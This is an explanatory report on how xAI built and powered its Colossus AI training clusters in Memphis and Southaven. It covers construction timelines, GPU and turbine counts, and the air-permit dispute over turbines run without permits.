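# How xAI built its Colossus clusters in Memphis faster than regulators could act

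## What is Colossus, and whose approval did it need?

Colossus is a group of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where the artificial intelligence company xAI trains Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company opened its first Memphis site in 2024, after what it says were 122 days of construction, and bought property for a second in March 2025. It brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the public grid to supply all the electricity the sites needed, and ran many of the turbines for months without air pollution permits. In its *Complaint* (2026), the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asks a federal court in Mississippi to halt the turbines that power the second site until xAI holds permits for them.

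A training cluster is a large number of AI chips wired together to train one model as a single machine. Training means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its output. Training a model like Grok on one chip would take far longer than a human lifetime, so the operator splits the work among many thousands of chips, which exchange their results throughout the run. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used to draw images on screens but also suit the arithmetic of AI.

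A cluster's size is usually measured by its number of GPUs, which roughly indicates how much calculation it can do, or by its power demand in megawatts (millions of watts). Megawatts are easier to compare over time because newer GPUs do much more work than older ones. Colossus 1, the first site, opened with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and an expected demand of 150 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per GPU. That is about twice what the chip itself can draw; the rest runs the other processors, the network and the cooling. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, describes the second site as part of a "gigawatt-scale" cluster. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and the whole city of Memphis has a peak demand of around three gigawatts.

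### The sites and their owner

The three most important sites are two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Shelby County Health Department (SCHD) issues air permits in Memphis. In Southaven, the state issues them, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) is the regulator. The addresses below come from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter sent to xAI two months before the lawsuit. They include the address of another data centre, which xAI announced in December 2025.

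| Site | Address | What it is | Air regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, southwest Memphis | Data centre in a former Electrolux factory, beside the Boxtown neighbourhood | SCHD |
| Colossus 2 | Tulane Road, Whitehaven, Memphis | Data centre | SCHD |
| Southaven plant | 2875 Stanton Road South, Southaven | Gas turbines that supply Colossus 2 | MDEQ |
| Third data centre ("Colossus 3") | 2400 Stateline Road West, Southaven | Data centre announced in December 2025 | MDEQ |

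The Southaven plant is about a mile from Colossus 2 and less than ten miles from Boxtown. Its electricity and exhaust cross the state line into Tennessee, but Mississippi has legal authority over the turbines. If xAI had put the same turbines next to Colossus 2, they would have been under Shelby County's authority.

Press reports often treat these places as one. Bisnow's *'Infrastructure Of The Future'* calls the site with the disputed turbines "a data center facility", although the computers are elsewhere. Accounts also differ on which data centres the plant powers. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP together with the legal organisation Earthjustice, names only Colossus 2. Rozier (2026), reporting from Southaven, wrote of several nearby data centres, two of them across the state line. The SpaceX prospectus uses "COLOSSUS II" for the company's data centres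 in both Memphis and Southaven, so the name can refer to one building or to several.

The permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026 allows 41 turbines at the Southaven site, but these are not the ones that had been running there since 2025. A report that xAI "has a permit for its turbines" may therefore be true of only one set.

xAI owns the Southaven property through a wholly owned subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC. MZX Tech is a Wyoming company based mainly in Texas, but xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, dealt with the Mississippi regulator on its behalf. In Memphis, another affiliate, CTC Property LLC, applied for permits. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, rebranded it as SpaceXAI in July, and began another change of name in October. Court papers and regulators' letters from the period use the name xAI, which remains the clearest name for the business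 behind all of these sites.

### Who decides what

No single body approves a data centre in the United States. The decisions fall to different offices, each with its own subject.

- Local government controls land and buildings through zoning and building permits. That means Memphis and Shelby County on the Tennessee side, and Southaven and DeSoto County on the Mississippi side.
- Grid power in Memphis comes from two public bodies. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) produces electricity for the region, and Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility, delivers it. A customer the size of Colossus needs both to agree. In May 2025 MLGW disclosed talks with xAI about as much as 1.1 gigawatts for Tulane Road, though xAI had made no final request.
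- Water treatment in Tennessee is a state matter. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) concerns the Colossus Water Recycling Plant, which CTC Property planned in order to reuse wastewater. Anyone who runs a sewage treatment system with no direct discharge to surface or underground waters needs such a permit.
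- Air pollution is the business of SCHD in Memphis. In Mississippi, MDEQ reviews applications and a state Permit Board issues the permits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stands above both: it sets the national standards, approves the states' rules and can enforce them.

A company that makes its own electricity can start its computers before the utilities have agreed to supply them. It then has the duties of a power plant operator, and air permitting becomes the main public check on the project. The dispute over Colossus therefore became one about air law.

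None of these approvals concerns the AI system. SCHD and MDEQ count the tons of pollution that leave a stack, regardless of what the electricity is used for. An applicant for a Mississippi construction permit must state its expected rate of emissions. The number of GPUs, the model being trained and its possible dangers don't affect the result. An air regulator could slow a training run by refusing to let turbines operate, but only on grounds of air quality.

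### How an air permit works

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, works through a sequence of decisions. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the sequence, citing the statute and Mississippi's rules. The brief argues one side of a dispute over whether the sequence applies to turbines on trailers at all.

The rules start with national limits on the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. Three of these pollutants matter most for gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form during combustion, irritate the airways and help produce the other two. Fine particulate matter (PM2.5) consists of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, forms in the air from NOx and other gases rather than coming out of a stack.

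Each state then writes a State Implementation Plan, its own set of rules for meeting the national limits. The plan must be at least as strict as the federal template. Once the EPA approves the plan, it is enforceable under federal law, so a breach of a Mississippi air rule can end up in federal court. The Act also lets private parties bring such cases, known as citizen suits.

Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for any new stationary source, large or small. A stationary source is a building, structure, facility or installation that emits regulated pollutants. The plan exempts fifteen categories, including recreational heaters, equipment for preparing food for sale, and "mobile sources". For everything else, the applicant states an expected emission rate, and the Permit Board sets that rate or a stricter one as the legal limit. The operator must certify that the finished work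 matches the permit before starting the equipment.

Larger sources need a second, more demanding approval under the Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) programme, which Congress created in 1977. The programme aims to keep air quality from getting worse in areas that officially meet the national standards; a separate programme covers areas that don't. DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, counts as meeting the standards, although the NAACP points to several years of monitoring data with ozone above the limit. For a plant like the one in Southaven, the PSD requirement begins at 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, the level that makes it a "major source".

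The 250-ton threshold applies to a source's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit in a year at full operation within its enforceable limits. Actual emissions may be much lower. Suppose a turbine emits 20 pounds of NOx an hour (an invented figure). A year has 8,760 hours, so the turbine's potential to emit is 175,200 pounds, or 87.6 US tons. Three such turbines would total about 263 tons and count as a major source, even if the owner promised to run them only in summer, because nobody can enforce that promise. A permit limiting them to half the hours in the year would lower the total to about 131 tons, which is below the threshold.

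Operators use this rule to keep a plant in the lighter category by accepting a binding limit, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. CTC Property applied for this status in January 2025 for 15 turbines at Colossus 1. According to the NAACP, the application put the turbines' formaldehyde emissions at 9.5 tons a year. Formaldehyde comes under separate rules for hazardous air pollutants, which classify a source as major at 10 tons a year of any one substance.

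A major source has to show three further things before it gets a PSD permit.

The plant must meet an emission limit that reflects the best available control technology, or BACT. The permitting authority sets this limit case by case, based on the greatest reduction it judges achievable after weighing energy use, environmental effects and cost. The limit applies continuously for as long as the plant runs. For NOx from gas turbines, the usual benchmark is selective catalytic reduction (SCR). An SCR system adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. Designers often aim to cut NOx by more than 90 percent, according to a 2019 EPA document in the NAACP's brief. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that the permit SCHD issued for Colossus 1 in July 2025 covers 15 turbines with SCR.

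The applicant must also use a computer model to estimate how much pollution will reach the ground and where, based on the planned emissions, stack heights and local weather. The authority can grant the permit only if the results show that the plant will not cause or contribute to a breach of the national standards.

The public must also have a chance to comment. Mississippi has to make the application available for review and may hold a hearing. It scheduled one on MZX Tech's application for the evening of 17 February 2026 in a public library, according to Desoto County News' *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant related to xAI*. Rozier reported that a couple of hundred people came and nobody spoke in favour.

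### Why the permit comes before construction

A company must have both the state construction permit and the PSD permit before it starts work. For PSD purposes, construction begins with permanent physical work on the site, such as laying foundations or underground pipes.

The permit comes before construction because of what it has to decide. Pollution controls are part of a plant's design. An SCR unit, for example, needs its own ducts, stack and catalyst, and takes time to install. If regulators set the limit after the turbines are in place, the plant either runs without the controls or stops while workers add them. Forecasts from modelling, like public comments, are most useful while the operator can still change the number of turbines or choose another site. Congress wrote into the Act that any decision to allow more pollution should follow "careful evaluation of all the consequences",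 and a regulator will find it much harder to refuse a permit for a finished plant that a customer already depends on.

Under Mississippi's rules, an operator that builds or runs equipment without a permit remains liable for doing so even if it receives a permit later.

Following this order takes time. MZX Tech applied for its PSD permit on 22 August 2025, revised the application in January and received the permit on 11 March 2026, more than six months after it applied. According to the NAACP, 18 turbines not included in that application were already powering Colossus 2 by November 2025.

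xAI's position was that those turbines needed no permit. MDEQ (2025) had agreed in a letter of 29 July, on the condition that each turbine stayed on its trailer and that xAI intended to keep it there for less than twelve months. Officials in Memphis had earlier cited an exemption of up to 364 days for the turbines at Colossus 1, Fortune (2025) reported, while a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center said that no such exemption existed for turbines.

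## How was a 100,000-GPU cluster built in 122 days?

The first estimates xAI received for a data centre of this size were 18 to 24 months. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide report by the venture capital firm BOND, quotes xAI's website as saying that the company "questioned everything, removed whatever was unnecessary" and finished in four months. xAI saved much of the time by postponing work or not having to do it. The building already existed, gas turbines substituted for grid power, and the permanent cooling came a year after the launch.

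### An empty factory

xAI looked for a large vacant building that it could convert. It considered seven or eight other sites before Musk settled on Memphis, in about a week, in March 2024. The appliance maker Electrolux had opened a factory there in 2012 and closed it in 2020, when it moved the work to Springfield, Tennessee. Phoenix Investors, a property company, bought the empty building for $35 million in December 2023. It has 785,000 square feet of floor space, about as much as ten football pitches.

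The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, also attributes the choice to a reliable power grid, ample land, the nearby Mississippi River and the chance to build a water recycling plant. But the factory's grid connection could carry only 8 megawatts, about a twentieth of what the cluster would need.

xAI put the cluster in an existing building, so the 122 days did not include constructing one. BOND compares the 122 days with the 234 days an average American house takes to build, but house builders start on bare ground. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) says xAI built the cluster "from scratch", but that is true only of the computers.

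### What xAI did early, late or not at all

A data centre developer normally secures a site, agrees a power supply with the utility and obtains permits, then puts up the building, installs power and cooling equipment, and finally brings in the computers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, assumes it takes 150 days after the roof is completed to fit out the interior, install the computers, connect the network and begin operating.

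xAI started with a completed roof, so 150 days is a fairer yardstick for Colossus 1 than two years. Measured that way, xAI was about a month faster than Epoch's standard assumption. It also had more to do than a usual fit-out, because a former appliance factory has neither the power supply nor the cooling of a data centre. xAI dealt with that by changing the order of the work:

- Power came from mobile generators first. Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, has the first of them arriving four months before the site powered up in September 2024. The grid connection reached 150 megawatts only in November.
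- The computers went in by stages. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline of the site, has 25,000 GPUs in place on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. Training on the first batches could begin while workers installed the rest.
- Cooling started with air-cooled chillers, refrigeration machines that stand outside the building. Large cooling towers appeared beside them in September 2025 and had replaced them entirely by February 2026. While xAI was removing chillers, Epoch's estimate of the site's computing capacity dropped by about a quarter, and it recovered in November 2025.
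- Approvals and publicity followed the work. xAI announced the project in June 2024, after construction had begun, and first applied for air permits in January 2025.

xAI used two server makers, Dell and Supermicro. Two suppliers can assemble machines at the same time, although Lockwood finds it unclear, in his notes on the cluster, what part either company played in the construction.

xAI then had to connect the machines. Because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step of training, one congested connection can hold up all of them. xAI chose a version of Ethernet, the common standard for computer networks, that Nvidia sells for AI clusters. Nvidia (2024), describing its own product, reports that the network kept 95 percent of its data throughput while training Grok, and that standard Ethernet would manage 60 percent at such a scale because thousands of data streams collide on the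 same links.

### When did the 122 days begin and end?

The 122-day figure comes from a post by Musk on 2 September 2024, which Fortune (2024) reproduced. He wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online "this weekend" and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". He gave no start date, but counting back from that weekend (31 August and 1 September) gives 1 or 2 May.

Other starting points give quite different totals.

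| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's decision for Memphis, March 2024 | Musk's post, 2 September | 155 to 185 |
| First visible work on the site, 24 April | Musk's post, 2 September | 131 |
| Start implied by Musk's count, 1 or 2 May | Launch weekend, 31 August to 1 September | 122 |
| Public announcement, 5 June | Musk's post, 2 September | 89 |

Outside evidence supports a start in late April or early May. The first sign of construction Epoch found is a new road on the site on 24 April, and Cleanview puts the first generators there around May. Sharp satellite images are sporadic, so the nine-day difference between Epoch's count and Musk's means little. Fortune's statement that xAI selected Memphis "only in June" seems to confuse the date of the announcement with the date of the decision.

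The first part of Colossus probably began operating in July 2024, with the rest following later. Some accounts say that Colossus was operating by July, and Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* combines that date with the 122 days. The two are compatible if the count starts when xAI chose Memphis, since 15 March to 15 July is also 122 days. But if Epoch's figure of 25,000 GPUs in August is right, the cluster can't have been complete in July.

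The number of GPUs has weaker outside support than the dates. Satellite images can't show how many chips are inside a building, and Epoch's timeline relies partly on company disclosures, including Musk's posts. Kennedy toured the building and repeated both the 100,000 GPUs and the 122 days in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, but Supermicro sponsored the tour. Calling the cluster "online" also doesn't establish that all 100,000 GPUs could run at full power on the same day. Epoch estimates they would have needed 139 megawatts, when the grid supplied 8 and generators had to cover the rest.

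The claimed timing holds up if "start" means the start of work on the site. The claim that all the GPUs were working by the end of the 122 days still rests on statements from xAI and Nvidia.

### What took 19 days?

Nvidia said training began 19 days after the first rack (a cabinet that holds a stack of servers) arrived on the floor. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the build "superhuman".

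Some reports say xAI installed all 100,000 chips in 19 days. Others say the 19 days were for planning, from the idea for the project to readiness to build. Nvidia's sentence supports neither version, because training can begin on part of a cluster. No outside source has dated the first rack's arrival as Epoch has dated the road, so the 19-day figure depends on Nvidia's account.

Epoch's figures also imply that xAI installed GPUs quickly, adding 75,000 in the 22 days before 2 September, or about 3,400 a day.

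### From 100,000 GPUs to 230,000

In his launch post, Musk promised that Colossus would double to 200,000 GPUs "in a few months", including 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H200 chips. According to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, xAI's website says the doubling took 92 days. That would put its completion in early December 2024, when the head of the Memphis chamber also described the expansion as done.

Epoch's date is 17 February 2025, 168 days after the launch. Around that day, Musk said the total was 200,000 GPUs, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000. Both dates could be right if the chips were in the building by December and xAI spent the winter bringing them into use, but no public evidence shows whether that happened.

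By July 2025 xAI had added 30,000 of Nvidia's next-generation GB200 chips. Epoch converts such mixtures into "H100 equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would do the same amount of calculation. The 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 equal about 276,000 H100 equivalents and need 340 megawatts of IT power, which is electricity for the computing hardware, excluding cooling. The site has stayed at about that size since.

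### Colossus 2

xAI's next site also began with an existing building. In March 2025 its affiliate CTC Property bought a property of about a million square feet on Tulane Road for almost $80 million. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing beside the building to 28 February and estimates the growth since then as follows.

| Date | H100 equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
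| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |

The October entry is for the first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors and falls 233 days after the clearing began. Epoch infers the date from Musk's posts and from images in which the batteries and turbines look complete, but *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) puts the start of operation in January 2026.

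Musk also announced in January that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, citing Epoch's analysis, reported that satellite images showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts. Cooling is a useful check because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and can't run for long without a way to remove it. Epoch estimated the computers' power at 239 megawatts that month. The site came close to one gigawatt about five months after Musk's announcement.

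SpaceX's accounts use another measure, "nameplate compute draw", which multiplies the number of GPUs installed by the power each can draw. Heffernan cites the company's quarterly report for values of 0.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2025 and 1.4 gigawatts a year later. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives 1.7 gigawatts for the end of September 2026. Epoch's June estimates for the two Memphis sites total about 1.3 gigawatts, close to the company's 1.4, but they are not fully independent because Epoch drew on GPU counts in SpaceX's prospectus. The measure also includes installed chips that may lack power, and Skidmore finds it unclear how much of the company's capacity in the area is operational.

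Heffernan quotes Musk as saying on 25 September 2026 that Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs, with 440,000 more due by November and possibly another 220,000 by late December. Some of the growth is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian trade report, describes two new sites there, a former training ground for police and firefighters and a warehouse that once stored Spam. xAI is converting the warehouse, again reusing an existing building. In October the company disclosed a notice from Mississippi's regulator alleging that earthworks at three sites had begun before a state stormwater permit covered them.

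### How other data centres compare

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch's data take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Colossus 2 had its first cluster in under eight months, less than the shortest time in that range. The first entry for Google's Fort Wayne site in Epoch's capacity table is dated September 2024, and Epoch expects the site's first computing power in December 2026, 27 months later. For Stargate Shackelford, which Oracle is building for OpenAI, the same interval is 17 months.

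In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis said Colossus 2 had taken six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months for clusters by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The six-month count favors xAI, because when Epoch saw 121 chillers on 8 September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts, the turbines weren't fully connected. Counting to October makes it nearly eight months, still about half the time the others took. SemiAnalysis also thought a gigawatt was possible three months later, which was too optimistic by roughly half a year.

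xAI's speed advantage is smaller at gigawatt scale. Colossus 2 took about fifteen and a half months to go from land clearing to 946 megawatts of IT power, while Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt sites can be built in two years or less. xAI's methods seem to have helped most with the first few hundred megawatts, where a converted building and temporary power save the most time. Later stages need new cooling arrays, new buildings and far more electricity, which every developer needs time to add.

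All of these comparisons are rough because companies define "operational" differently and Epoch starts counting at visible land clearing, which leaves out the months a developer spends on design, negotiations and chip orders. xAI's figures are shorter for the same reason.

Being first kept Colossus 1 at the top of Epoch AI's table of the largest AI data centres for less than ten months, from 2 September 2024 until 23 June 2025, when a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic overtook it. Microsoft and Meta sites also held the lead before Colossus 2 took it in the summer of 2026. In September Epoch ranked Colossus 2 first at about 946 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had New Carlisle ahead at 1,037 megawatts, but Epoch AI's database overview names Colossus 2 as the largest. The order of the two is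 uncertain because Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

Sources disagree about whether the company will keep building this way. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) argues that SpaceX may be the fastest data centre builder in the world and counts 3.6 gigawatts under construction. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that the rocket engineers Musk put in charge of the data centres are taking a very different approach from the earlier rush.

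### Who uses the clusters now

xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok and now rents out all of it to a competitor. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an agreement to use the site's entire capacity, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by 1 June.

The rental soon extended to Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across both sites, with a reduced fee in the first two months. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Heffernan treats the sum as the price of Colossus 1 alone, which doesn't match the prospectus.

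xAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies. At the time of the prospectus, xAI was training Grok 5 there. Epoch also lists Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX arranged to buy, as a user. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, in a contract that Robonomics' *SpaceX* quotes. Robonomics assumes those GPUs are at Colossus 2 and adds an estimated 95,000 for Anthropic, which would give the two customers more than a third of the 550,000 GPUs then at the site. Reflection AI, another developer, has rented capacity there since July, according to Heffernan.

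## How was Colossus powered before the grid could supply it?

When xAI began converting the Electrolux factory in the spring of 2024, the building's grid connection could carry about 8 megawatts, and the planned cluster needed about 150. xAI covered most of the difference with trailer-mounted gas turbines parked beside the building. It did the same on a much larger scale for Colossus 2 in 2025 and 2026, with turbines about a mile away in Southaven.

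### Waiting for a substation

A 150-megawatt connection in Memphis would add load equal to about 5 percent of the city's peak demand. The utility's engineers first have to study whether the lines, transformers and power stations could carry that load on the hottest afternoon of the year, even with one large component out of service. They then design any reinforcements the grid needs, and the utility and the customer agree who pays for them. Factories build large transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers to order, which can take longer than the construction work. The last steps are building the substation (the yard of transformers that lowers the voltage for the site), testing the equipment and switching on the power. SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus that securing power can involve "complex, long-lead-time arrangements".

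TVA's board approved 150 megawatts of grid power for Colossus 1 in November 2024, two months after the launch. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced in May 2025 that the new 150-megawatt substation was connected. If the connection is dated to that announcement, the turbines had to supply much of the cluster's power for about eight months after the launch. The chamber expected a second substation in the autumn of 2025.

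Building a new substation of that size in about a year is quick for a utility, but the computers arrived much sooner.

Colossus 2 needed more grid power than the first Colossus. xAI discussed 1.1 gigawatts with MLGW for the Tulane Road site, more than a third of the city's peak demand. Skidmore reported in 2026 that TVA had connected the site, but by then the cluster had been running on the Southaven turbines for months.

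### How a trailer-mounted turbine works

A gas turbine works like a jet engine that drives a generator instead of an aircraft. A compressor squeezes air, burners add natural gas and ignite the mixture, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that turn the compressor and the generator. A simple-cycle plant releases the exhaust through a stack while it is still very hot. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine. This produces more electricity from the same gas, but the boilers and cooling equipment it requires take years to build.

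Simple-cycle turbines waste much of their fuel's energy as heat. *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), a letter from the local group Memphis Community Against Pollution and its allies to the county health department, cites the data sheet for the SMT-130, a 16-megawatt trailer unit made by Solar Turbines. It burns 9,630 British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so the turbine converts about 35 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with around 60 percent for the best combined-cycle plants. At full power, it uses about 45 megawatts of fuel energy to produce 16 megawatts of electricity.

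A trailer unit saves time because a factory has already assembled and tested the turbine, generator and controls, and an owner can rent the same machine to one customer after another. The site needs firm ground, a gas supply and a way to carry the electricity away.

An SMT-130 turbine is 14 feet tall, almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to specifications the NAACP filed in court, and another model in Southaven weighs twice as much. The NAACP's engineer found the Southaven turbines on concrete pads, each with its own gas, water and electric lines, and counted seventeen transformers. The larger models inject the water into their burners to cool the flame, which reduces NOx.

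MZX Tech, xAI's subsidiary, bought the Southaven property in July 2025 and had three turbines there on 1 August. Fifteen more arrived between 18 and 29 August. All 18 were supplying Colossus 2 by early November, about ten weeks after the last one arrived and less than four months after the purchase.

### Why the computers need batteries

A training cluster is difficult for a small power plant to supply because its GPUs all calculate at once and then all pause to exchange results, often within a few seconds. Demand falls during each pause and jumps back when the calculation resumes. If the pauses cut the demand of a 150-megawatt cluster by a third (an invented figure), demand would repeatedly fall and rise by 50 megawatts, about the output of three SMT-130 turbines. A software crash can cause a deeper and longer drop.

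A turbine can't follow changes that fast. When demand drops, the shaft speeds up until the controls cut the fuel, and when demand returns, the shaft slows down. The shaft's speed sets the frequency of the current, and if the frequency strays too far, protective equipment disconnects the generator. A site with twenty generators of its own has far less spinning metal to absorb these changes than the public grid, which spreads them across hundreds of generators.

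Batteries respond within a fraction of a second. They charge during the pauses and discharge when demand jumps, so the load on the turbines stays nearly steady. xAI reportedly has 168 Tesla Megapacks, battery units the size of shipping containers, at Colossus 1. At 1.9 megawatts each, the rating of the two-hour version, they could together deliver about 320 megawatts for two hours, close to the 340 megawatts that Epoch estimates for the site's computers. They can cover a short outage, but they need turbines or the grid to recharge them.

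Colossus 2 uses the same combination. According to ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, SpaceX told investors that in 2026 it had deployed the first gigawatt-scale Megapack installation, paired with gas turbines.

### The turbines in Memphis

The best early turbine count comes from the letter by Memphis Community Against Pollution and its allies dated 26 August 2024, a week before Musk announced that the cluster was online. It lists four SMT-130s and at least 14 smaller turbines, reportedly 2.5 megawatts each, totalling 99 megawatts. The groups identified the large units from photographs taken at the property line and counted turbines on satellite images, but could not confirm the make of the small ones. Later counts come from the Southern Environmental Law Center's press release *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

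| Date | Turbines | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | At least 18 installed, and 3 on site but not yet operating | About 100 MW | Memphis Community Against Pollution |
| April 2025 | 35 installed | About 421 MW | Southern Environmental Law Center |
| 1 July 2025 | At least 24 on site | No figure | Southern Environmental Law Center |
| From 2 July 2025 | 15 with a permit | About 247 MW | NAACP for the model; capacity calculated |

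In August, the turbines in the letter and the 8-megawatt connection added up to 107 megawatts, less than the 139 megawatts that Epoch estimates the 100,000 GPUs needed. This matters for the claim that all the GPUs were working by the start of September, because running every one at full power would have required the three waiting turbines, a larger supply from the utility, or both.

By April 2025 the number of turbines had roughly doubled and their capacity had quadrupled, so most of the new turbines must have been larger. xAI had meanwhile expanded the cluster to 200,000 GPUs. Almost all the turbines were in use. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in *'A different set of rules'* that thermal images the law center released that month showed more than 30 running.

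When the substation came online in May, the chamber said that xAI would remove about half of the turbines over the next two months and keep the rest until the second substation was ready. A satellite image from 1 July showed at least 24 of the 35 still on site, so xAI had removed at most 11. The 15 turbines with a permit have stayed. The chamber had said they would later serve as backup, and Floodlight used a thermal camera to find some of them running in late January 2026.

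### The turbines in Southaven

The most complete list for Southaven is an appendix to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with MZX Tech dated 30 July. It gives the model, capacity and arrival date of all 69 trailer-mounted turbines at the plant:

- 14 SMT-130s of 16.48 megawatts each
- 34 TM2500s, a General Electric design based on an aircraft engine, of 20 to 30 megawatts each
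- 21 Mitsubishi FT8s, also derived from an aircraft engine, of 30 megawatts each

Their nameplate capacity, the maximum the manufacturer rates them for, comes to 1,776 megawatts. MZX Tech expected about 1,700 under local conditions.

Other counts matched this list up to January 2026 but were lower from April on. The NAACP relied on the company's correspondence with the state and on aerial photographs. Engadget's *Elon Musk just can't stop (potentially) violating the Clean Air Act* repeated a count of 46 that Mississippi Today, a nonprofit news site, had obtained from the state regulator in May 2026. In June, Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* gave a figure of 57 from court filings. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) used regulators' emails for a count of 59 in mid-July.

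| Date | Units in the state's list | Nameplate capacity | Count published around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 18 (NAACP) |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 | 576 MW | 27, at least 495 MW (NAACP) |
| 14 April 2026 | 37 | 876 MW | 33 (NAACP) |
| 6 May 2026 | 54 | 1,346 MW | 46 (Engadget) |
| 10 June 2026 | 60 | 1,506 MW | 57 (Mississippi Today) |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW | 59 (Stanciuc) |

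The higher turbine counts are more credible than the lower ones, because the dates in the state's list came from MZX Tech, which had no obvious reason to overstate a fleet that was the subject of a lawsuit. Part of the gap is probably delay, since nine of the 69 turbines arrived between 9 and 15 July, just as the count of 59 appeared. Some turbines on the list may also have been on the property for days before they were recognisable in photographs. The two capacity figures for the 27 units are easier to reconcile, because MZX Tech expected them to deliver about 505 megawatts in local conditions, close to the NAACP's 495.

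These figures don't show how many turbines run at once. In late January 2026, Floodlight used a drone with a thermal camera and found 15 of the 27 turbines hot, a sign that they were running. One flight can't establish how the plant runs on an ordinary day, but the count is plausible. Fifteen turbines of average size would deliver around 280 megawatts, and Epoch estimated that the computers used 239 megawatts that month, before cooling.

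The plant kept a similar margin as it grew. The nameplate capacity on the state's list was 1.7 times Epoch's estimate of the Colossus 2 computers' demand in October 2025, 1.8 times in early April 2026 and 1.6 times in mid-June. Some of the excess runs the cooling, and some covers breakdowns and maintenance, because a site without a full grid supply has to keep its own spares. Hot weather also reduces a turbine's output because warm air is thinner. Adding up the full ratings of every turbine on site would therefore overstate how much electricity the plant produces.

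The timing also suggests that the computers depended closely on the turbines. xAI added 23 turbines between 14 April and 10 June 2026, and the site's computing power roughly doubled between 6 April and 15 June, according to Epoch.

### What a day of waiting costs

Turbine power usually costs more than grid power, and xAI had to find turbines, gas to run them and space to put them. A rough calculation shows why using them was still worthwhile.

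Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour, an illustrative price for chips of the H100 generation. A cluster of 100,000 would bring in $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. Suppose also that turbine power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than utility power. A 150-megawatt cluster uses 3,600 megawatt-hours a day, so the extra cost would be $180,000, less than 4 percent of the day's revenue.

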